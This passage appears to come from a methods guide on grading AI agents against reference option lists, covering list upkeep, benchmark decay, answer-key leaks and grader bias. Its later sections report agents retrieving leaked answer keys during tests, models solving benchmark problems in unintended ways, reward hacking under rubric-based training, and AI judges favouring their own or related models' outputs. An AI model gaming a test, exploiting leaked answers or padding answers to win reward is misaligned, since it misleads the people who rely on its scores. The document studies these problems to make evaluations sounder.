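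Regrading then lowers the relative grade of air freight to 0.54 and that of the second supplier to 0.77, and adds 15 points to the regret of every earlier choice. The recall of an agent that considered all three original options falls from 1 to 3/4. The compilers should keep the old version and its grades, and never compare grades from different versions.

Graders should review every unlisted choice, not just those that a developer appeals. Developers will appeal when their agent made a good choice and keep quiet when it made a foolish one, so a list that grew only through appeals would favor whoever appealed most.

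Until the panel has met, the compilers can report a range for an agent's average score. If an agent made unlisted choices in 30 of 100 decisions and averaged 0.60 on the other 70, its overall average is between 0.42, if all 30 turn out to be the worst choices available, and 0.72, if they all turn out to be the best. If another agent's score falls within that range, the compilers can't yet say which agent is better.

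## Keeping the list current as the agent's environment changes

A list that was right in March can be wrong by September. Suppose the original supplier runs late again in September and the grader still uses the March list, in which waiting is worth 20 points, air freight 55, the second supplier 70 and the sister plant 85. An agent that orders from the second supplier gets a relative grade of 0.77 and a regret of 15, as before. The table shows the grade and regret it should get after each of four changes in its environment.

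| Change since March | Correct relative grade | Correct regret | Grade from the March list |
|---|---|---|---|
| An option disappears: the sister plant has sold its spare stock | 1.00 | 0 | Too low |
| An option appears: the company has approved a third supplier, worth 95 points | 0.67 | 25 | Too high |
| A value shifts: the second supplier has become unreliable and is worth 50 points | 0.46 | 35 | Too high |
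| The agent gains authority: it may now buy from the broker, worth 80 points | 0.77 | 15 | Correct |

A change in an option's value can also make the old grade too low. If transport costs cut the sister plant's value to 72 points, the agent would deserve 0.96. The new authority to buy from the broker doesn't affect this agent's grade, but only because the sister plant is still the better option. An agent that bought from the broker should now get 0.92, but a grader using the March list would report that it had exceeded its authority.

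New tools and permissions are the easiest changes to handle because they appear in the decision record. The compilers can also check whether a new permission makes any of the options they rejected feasible.

### Old decisions and new ones

None of these changes should affect the grade for the March decision. Its list covers the options available on the date of that decision, and it changes only if the compilers learn something new about the agent's environment in March.

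Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) studied the same problem in law. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, they tested five language models on 312 questions about German statutes and looked for two opposite errors: applying a rule that an amendment had replaced, and applying a new rule to facts that the old one governs. A grader could make the first error by grading a September decision against the March list, and the second by faulting a March decision for ignoring a supplier that the company approved later.

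Most legal benchmarks treat the law as fixed, according to *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026). *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law with 1,670 items, is an exception. It ties every citation in its answer key to the version in force on the date of the court's decision and pairs that version with the current text. Compilers of option sets can similarly give every option and value a start date and, once they know it, an end date. The grader then selects the entries that were valid on the day of the agent's decision, so the same file works for decisions made in March and in September.

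### A simple model of decay

Suppose each option has a 2% chance per month of becoming invalid. The share still valid after $t$ months is

$$0.98^t$$

which is 78% after a year, so a list of 20 options keeps about 16. The chance that all 20 are still valid is 67% after one month and less than 1% after a year. The best option's chance of lasting the year is 78% however long the list is.

That calculation leaves out new options. If they appear as fast as old ones vanish, there will still be 20 valid options after a year, but the list will contain only 16 of them, along with 4 that no longer work.

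The model also assumes all options are equally fragile, which is probably wrong. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked 19,099 entries in the official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. On a typical day, about 1.5% of the entries changed. Compounded over 30 days, that rate would mean 35.8% of entries changed, but only 11.9% did, because the same few entries kept changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

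Options may behave similarly. Suppose 5 of the 20, such as spare stock and temporary discounts, each have an 8% chance of disappearing every month, and the other 15 are permanent. The average monthly loss rate still starts at 2%, but the list keeps about 17 options after a year instead of 16, and 15 after three years instead of 10.

### How fast tests of web agents expire

Nobody has measured how fast reference option sets decay. The closest evidence comes from tests in which agents carry out tasks on real websites.

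*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 650 tasks sampled from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The team then built a new test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites.

The new test soon needed repairs too. The update log of *Online-Mind2Web* shows that 36 of its 300 tasks were replaced on November 3, 2025, seven months after the previous update, because they no longer worked or their sites had begun checking for bots. That is about 1.8% a month, close to the rate in the model. The maintainers replaced 10 more by January 2, 2026. They rely partly on users' reports, so they may have missed some expired tasks. Three of the six tasks updated in April needed replacing again by November, a much higher share than the 33 of the other 294.

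WebVoyager, an older test with 643 tasks on 15 sites, became partly outdated without regular maintenance. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of which had passed, such as a request for a hotel in January 2024. Different evaluators removed 3, 8 or 55 tasks, or didn't say how many, and many of the 55 were merely difficult. Akkil and colleagues replaced the fixed dates with relative ones, such as 20 days after the test. The same fix works in an option set for wording like "order by March 4", but not for an option that names a supplier that has closed.

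Removing tasks can change a score substantially. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after the researchers removed tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from their network.

Sometimes the task still works but its answer key is wrong. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that in 13 of 100 public tasks, the reference answer either no longer matched the live site or defined the quantity differently. It recommends storing a timestamped screenshot with each answer. For the late delivery, the equivalent would be a dated copy of the freight quote that the 55 points are based on.

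These rates are only a rough guide to options. Moving a button on a website can break a task, though it would rarely stop a company from ordering parts. But a purchasing option can disappear overnight when someone else buys the stock.

### Search collections over time

The LongEval campaigns measure how search systems' scores and rankings change over time by testing the same systems on successive snapshots of a changing collection. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the web task, the best system in August 2023 scored 0.381 that month, down from 0.487 in March. The ranking of systems changed much less, with a Kendall's tau of 0.930 between March and May and 0.893 between March and August. On a newer collection of scientific papers, tau was only 0.500 between two snapshots taken about two months apart, so stable rankings are not guaranteed.

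Information can also move instead of disappearing. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a collection of technical documentation a year after the original. The questions concerned LangChain, a software toolkit whose documentation had shrunk by 67%. The new collection still fully supported 202 of the 203 questions, because other projects' files now covered much of the same material. LangChain's share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. Search model rankings on the two collections agreed closely on recall (tau 0.978) but less well on how many key facts each model found (0.692).

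Broad options may last longer than detailed ones. If the sister plant sells its stock, another plant may have some, so "get the parts elsewhere" may still be possible. The compilers should look for another way to carry out an option before they delete it.

### Grading by superseded guidance

An outdated answer key can penalize an agent for being right. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined time-sensitive questions in five popular tests of factual knowledge. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the reference answers to these questions were outdated. One test from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country. Depending on the model and the test, 8% to 24% of the models' answers were up to date but marked wrong. These figures are approximate because the automated search used to find the current answers was about 90% accurate.

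Medicine and law have official guidance that can serve as an answer key, but it changes too. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that clinical guidelines can become outdated in the several years between revisions, and that recommendations often differ between countries. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI, describes an answer that followed guidelines from 2018 and ignored more precise laboratory measurements. A grader using those guidelines as the answer key would have given that answer credit.

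Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. The most common kind was an addition (541 cases, or 32%). Others changed a dose, a threshold or the patients who qualify. If option sets change in the same way, compilers who only delete invalid entries will miss many of the changes.

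### Five remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the environment | Grades describe conditions that may no longer exist | Anything that changed after the freeze |
| Date every entry | Extra record-keeping | Changes nobody has looked for |
| Review on a schedule | Staff time, even if nothing has changed | Changes between reviews |
| Review after a trigger | Monitoring and false alarms | Changes that set off no trigger |
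| Rebuild continuously | Repeated work by experts, and scores that are hard to compare | Options that none of the sources propose |

**Freezing** means testing every agent in a saved copy of the company's systems as they were in March. This keeps scores comparable, but the copy has to include everything the options depend on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks in packaged software environments. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports defects in 28 of these tasks within months of release. In 12 of the 28, an outside change, such as a new version of a software package, caused the defect.

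Compilers can use the decay model to time **scheduled reviews**. At 2% a month, the chance that the best option has vanished reaches 6% after three months and 22% after a year. To keep it below 5%, they would have to review the list about every ten weeks. They can also publish an expiry date, as *Fara-7B* (2025) does for a set of web tasks designed to stay valid through November 2025. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its maintainers to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals, logging every change as a new version and archiving the old versions.

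**Triggers**, such as a new tool description, an expired contract or a change in the agent's spending limit, catch some changes sooner. Tools can change quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of remote tool servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. But descriptions and version numbers don't reveal every change. In *ProbeID* (2026), seven tools drifted over 77 days while every server's recorded version stayed the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a database tool that changed data in read-only mode in one release and rejected the same request in another.

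Testing what the tools do is safer. Buchanan and colleagues rerun a known-correct solution to each task, partly because the cheaper models they used as auditors agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted. Whoever compiles an option set can likewise repeat each option's dry run monthly. This can reveal options that have stopped working, but not new ones.

A rise in unlisted choices can be a sign of new options. Suppose 5% of agents' choices are normally unlisted. The compilers could review the list whenever a batch of 20 choices includes at least 4 unlisted ones. At the normal rate, only 1.6% of batches would meet that threshold by chance. If the rate rose to 20%, 59% would. The compilers can't tell from the count alone whether the environment has changed or the agent has become more inventive, but the list needs a review in either case.

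Rechecking only the entries that have changed before saves effort, but it missed most changes when Bharti tested it on the tool registry with enough capacity to recheck 5% of the entries. The rule caught only about 20% of the known entries whose descriptions later changed, and it couldn't catch new entries, which accounted for about half of all changes. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as it changes and also sweeping the whole catalog periodically.

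**Continuous rebuilding** repeats the whole process of making the list. Models can do some of the work, but people still need to check it. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old medical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9% into its new recommendations. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit, 57% of the tasks that the automated process flagged were repaired, and the process flagged 71% of all repaired tasks. Those figures may overstate its accuracy, because the same process had helped choose the repairs.

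For the late delivery, a sensible combination would be dated entries, monthly dry runs, a review every quarter or after a trigger, and a full rebuild once a year. A company whose suppliers rarely change could do less.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Every new version of the lists makes old scores harder to interpret. If an agent averaged 0.70 last year and its successor averages 0.66 on the new lists, the successor may be worse or the decisions may have become harder.

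The most direct solution is to rerun all the agents on the new version. *RMSWeb* (2026) ran every model within the same period because scores on live websites can drift. Rerunning agents is expensive, and it is impossible if a developer has withdrawn an old model.

A cheaper method is to run some agents on both versions and fit a line. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agents when they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released version 2.1:

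$$\text{new score} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{old score}$$

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score 64.5% on the new one. The two versions ranked agents very similarly (Spearman correlation 0.958), but a single agent's score can be far from the expected one. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored more than 7 points above its expected score and rose three places.

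LongEval uses a fixed reference system, called a pivot, to separate changes in a system's performance from changes in the collection. The pivot is a simple keyword search, which scored 0.282 in March and 0.254 in August. The best August system led the pivot by 0.205 in March and 0.127 in August, so its score fell by more than the pivot's. For option sets, the pivot could be an agent built on a model whose weights the compilers can download and keep, so they can rerun it with every version of the set.

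Cases that appear in both versions are useful when no agent has taken both. For example, the old version might have 100 decisions, and the new one might keep 60 of them with unchanged lists and add 40.

| Agent | Version taken | Average on all 100 | Average on the 60 shared decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Old | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Y | New | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Agent X has the higher overall score, but Agent Y did better on the decisions they both faced. After two websites became unusable, *PRO-CUA* (2026) recalculated earlier models' averages without them to make the same kind of comparison.

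Sixty shared decisions may be too few to tell whether Y is the better agent. If the difference between the two agents' grades has a standard deviation of 0.3 from one decision to the next, the standard error of Y's lead is 0.3/√60, or about 0.04, which is nearly as large as the lead of 0.05. With 200 shared decisions it would be about 0.02. The shared decisions are also the ones whose options haven't changed, so they can't be used to tell which agent handles changes in suppliers, prices and permissions better.

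## Preventing the list from leaking into agents and graders

An up-to-date list is still a poor test if the agent has already seen it. Suppose the compilers publish the list for the late delivery, and a developer later trains a model on text that includes it. An agent built on that model may name the sister plant and get full marks. The grader can't tell whether the agent worked out the answer or remembered it.

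### How a list reaches an agent

The simplest way for a list to leak is for someone to publish it online and developers to then train models on it, since they use huge amounts of text from the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested eleven models without search tools on benchmarks that are supposed to require searching. The Decoder reports that one of them, MiniMax M2.5, still solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model could have memorized an answer key or learned the facts elsewhere, and the score doesn't show which. Similarly, an agent may name air freight because it saw the option list or because companies often use air freight.

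An agent with a search tool can also find the list during the test, which Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call search-time contamination. Their paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, reports that agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3% of the questions in three common tests. It also reports a difference of up to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Accuracy on the affected questions fell once the researchers blocked the site.

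Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked whether agents searching the open web found leaked material from six medical tests. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test. It got about 95% of those questions right, compared with 85% of the rest. They estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4 percentage points, with the largest effect on a set of 149 HLE questions. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions where its search results showed no sign of the test. But it found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points. Some of the gap may exist because the questions with no sign of the test were harder.

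A high leak rate doesn't always mean a much higher score. On 100 questions from another medical test, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Corrections to published scores have also been small. Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6, from 86.81% to 86.57% and from 83.97% to 83.73%, after finding more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. It made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 82.62% to 82.07% and from 74.72% to 74.01%. It reran 11 of the problems for each model with the leaks removed, and Opus still solved 8 while Sonnet solved 5. These corrections don't measure the full effect, because earlier checks had already caught other cases.

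Source documents can be a third route for leaks, even if the list is secret. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to use curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 questions that Gemini answered, but its leak rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles. An option set made from environmental impact statements or Python proposals has the same weakness, because those documents name the rejected options and the final choice.

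Old purchasing tickets are harder to classify. An agent that looks up how buyers handled earlier late deliveries is doing good work, so the compilers shouldn't block the whole ticket system. They should block only the list and any ticket about this delivery written after the date in the decision record.

Finally, using the list as a training reward can teach a model the options even if the model never reads the list.

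### What a leak does to the grades

*Insider Knowledge* comes closest to testing what happens when an option list leaks. The researchers built a system that writes reports, and a grader scored each report by how many key facts from a hidden list it covered. When they gave the system the exact list, its recall of those facts rose by 44% to 59%. When they also gave it the grader's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. They don't believe the reports improved that much. They themselves compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from the system with inside knowledge, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts.

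An agent that has seen the option list could raise its recall from 3/4 to 1 without thinking any harder, and it would have less reason to look for options better than those listed.

An agent that remembers the old list may make worse choices when the situation changes. Suppose the sister plant has sold its spare stock, and the agent asks the plant for parts anyway. If the agent learns of the problem too late to do anything else, it has in effect waited, which is worth 20 points. Its relative grade is 0, and its regret is 50 because it could have scored 70 points by ordering from the second supplier.

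Leaks also spoil the estimate of how many options are missing. If a model has memorized nine options from an earlier version of the list and names only those in 60 runs, each at least twice, there are no singletons (options named only once). The estimated coverage is then 100%, however many options the earlier compilers missed.

A small leak can change which of two agents ranks higher when their scores are close. If an agent finds the lists for 3 of 100 decisions and its grade on those rises from 0.60 to 1.00, its average goes up by 0.012, which is more than agent P's 0.01 lead over agent Q in the earlier example.

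### Rewarding an agent for naming options

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a developer used recall of the listed options as the score, the model would learn to name as many options as possible, because recall doesn't penalize bad suggestions or require the model to compare options.

Training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, has produced something similar. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions while another model checked its answers against a rubric. They then had three stronger models compare the trained model's medical answers with those it gave before training. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred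 the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% concerned accuracy or things to leave out. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and there was only one training run per setup. Recall is an even more lopsided reward because it only credits including options.

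A weak checker makes this worse. When GPT-4o-mini checked the medical answers, the share of newly earned credits that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The checkers often gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied the point, or mentioned the right general topic. A checker like that might accept "look for other sources of supply" as a mention of the sister plant.

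Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the criteria during training and uses a stronger judge from another model family to measure how much the training judge overrates the answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria as the model's errors reveal weaknesses. These methods may help a developer train a better agent, but any list used in training is no longer a fair test of that agent.

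A reward for naming options should at least charge for bad ones. One possible rule is

$$\text{score} = \frac{h - 0.5\,d - f}{|L|}$$

where $h$ is the number of listed options the agent names, $d$ is the number of padded ones and $f$ is the number of infeasible ones. A padded option repeats another or is too poor to be serious. The table applies the rule to three agents facing the late delivery.

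| What the agent names | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three listed options | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All four, plus one padded option | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| All four, plus the broker and six padded options | 1.00 | 0 |

If an agent thinks an option has probability $p$ of earning credit and would otherwise count as padding, naming it raises the expected score only if $p > 0.5(1-p)$, so $p$ must be above one third. The compilers can raise the penalty if agents still pad their lists. They shouldn't penalize an agent for mentioning the broker only to rule it out, or for naming a serious option missing from the reference list, which should go to the panel for unlisted choices.

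The rule is untested, and it still doesn't show whether the agent weighed the options. Most of the reward should therefore depend on the regret of the agent's choice, preferably on decisions that the compilers keep out of the test.

### Graders with a connection to the agent or the list

Graders need separate protection. A grader trained on the March list might keep giving the sister plant full marks in September. It would also review the list poorly, because it would tend to agree with whatever it had memorized.

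A grader can also favor an agent without having seen the list. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that score a model trained on their own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the students against one another. For each student, they compared the win rate from its own teacher, $w_{\text{own}}$, with the average of the win rates from the two judges, $\bar w$:

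$$\text{excess} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar w}{\bar w}$$

If a student wins 60% of comparisons with its teacher as the judge and 40% with the other judge, the excess is 20%. The leakage score is the average excess for the two students in a pair. The table gives the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
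|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect wasn't universal. The bias is hard to detect because the judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers. Prompting against the bias didn't help, but adjusting the scores with human-labeled examples cut one measure of it from 17.8 to 7.3. An option set could have the same problem if the model that grades an agent also wrote the agent's training text.

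The models in that study are old, but newer ones still favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank the eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer. All eight models favored their own answers, with or without a rubric.

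Specific criteria don't remove a grader's bias toward its own model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias on coding tests with definite right answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, though most other judges showed much smaller effects. In a medical test without definite answers, self-preference shifted scores by up to about 10 points out of 100. Criteria that deduct points were especially vulnerable, so a grader from the agent's own family shouldn't decide which of the agent's options count as padding.

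Compilers should check for family bias by having several graders score each agent and comparing the scores that agent receives. Comparing one grader's scores across model families can mislead, because the families' answers may differ in quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models. Comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look very biased (16 points) and Yi hardly biased at all, but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Comparing different judges' support for the same family put the bias at 7.6 points for both.

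Family bias doesn't always change the ranking. In *Re-Search* (2026), judges rated models from their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but leaving out the same-family judge didn't change the order of the models. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency that had little effect on the comparison between models, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage. The bias matters most when agents are nearly tied, or when a grader has to value an unlisted option that could become the new best.

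Using one model to build a whole test causes related problems. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a search collection with 82 queries, some written by people and some by models, and relevance labels from both people and GPT-4. Using GPT-4's labels raised one measure of search quality by 0.207 and another by 0.069, on scales from 0 to 1. GPT-based search systems gained a further 0.032 on the second measure but no significant extra on the first. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic data distorts absolute scores more than comparisons between systems, but they tested only one collection.

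### Testing for a leak

The most direct test for leaks is for the compilers to write a private twin of each published decision, equally hard but with different companies, parts and quantities. An agent that has seen the published list should do worse on the twins. A blog post by tianpan.co (2026) describes a project called Retro-Holdouts that did this for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found scores inflated by up to 16 points. The post also cites a model that scored 93.9% on one coding test and 45.9% on another with better protection against leaks, though the tests contain different tasks, so some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty.

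The compilers can also check whether the twins are harder by testing an agent that can't have seen the list, such as one that has no search access and runs on a model trained before the list was published.

| Agent | Published cases | Twin cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent under test | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Agent that can't have seen the list | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

The estimated effect of the leak is 0.14 − 0.03, or 0.11. If the drop has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.10 requires about 70 pairs.

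The compilers can also change a constraint so that the listed best option is wrong. For example, the new record might show that the sister plant has no spare stock. An agent that still tries to borrow from that plant may be remembering the list or may have read the record carelessly. If the agent that can't have seen the list makes the same mistake just as often, carelessness is the better explanation.

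Matching order or wording can be stronger evidence that an agent has seen the list. If the published list has ten options in random order, an agent that names all ten has about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of matching that order by luck. The order has to be random because many agents would start with the cheapest or most obvious option anyway. This test misses any agent that rearranges and rewords what it has seen.

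The compilers can check the pages the agent visited for leaks during a search. Wang and colleagues had a model do this, and on one test it caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms. The check requires the full search history, which commercial agents often don't provide.

A marker string is a long random sequence that the list's compilers put in every file containing the list. If a model can complete the string, its training data probably included one of those files. Developers who don't want to train on the list can also filter out any file that contains the string. Neither use works if someone copies the options without the string, so a model's failure to complete it doesn't rule out a leak.

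### Keeping the list private

The strongest safeguard is to keep the list away from agents and their developers. The compilers can store it with the grader, outside the agent's environment, and run the agent in a sandbox with saved documents instead of an open search tool. *Insider Knowledge* recommends evaluation platforms that hide the answer key from the people whose systems are being tested. Scores still reveal a little about the list, so the organizers should report only averages over many decisions and limit how often a developer can submit an agent.

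Even a private list gets less useful the longer the compilers use it. They could keep 120 decisions in the test and replace 30 every quarter, so that each lasts a year. The 90 that remain would still allow comparisons between versions. The compilers would need 120 new lists a year, and replacing decisions won't help much if the new ones resemble the old ones, because an agent trained on retired lists might learn to suggest a sister plant every time.

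Different model families should propose the options, value them and grade the agents. This is difficult when the agents under test cover all the leading families. Excluding graders from an agent's own family helps, but different panels then grade different agents, so the compilers have to correct for each grader's strictness. Different families also make some of the same mistakes, and Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

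Secrecy makes the list harder to check. Outsiders can't point out a missing option, an infeasible entry or a bad value in a list they can't see, and a developer whose agent got a low grade has to trust the compilers. Publishing each list when it leaves the test allows outside review, but up to a year late. In the meantime, the compilers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list after seeing the results. They can also let a few outside experts inspect a random sample of the current lists under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of errors they find.
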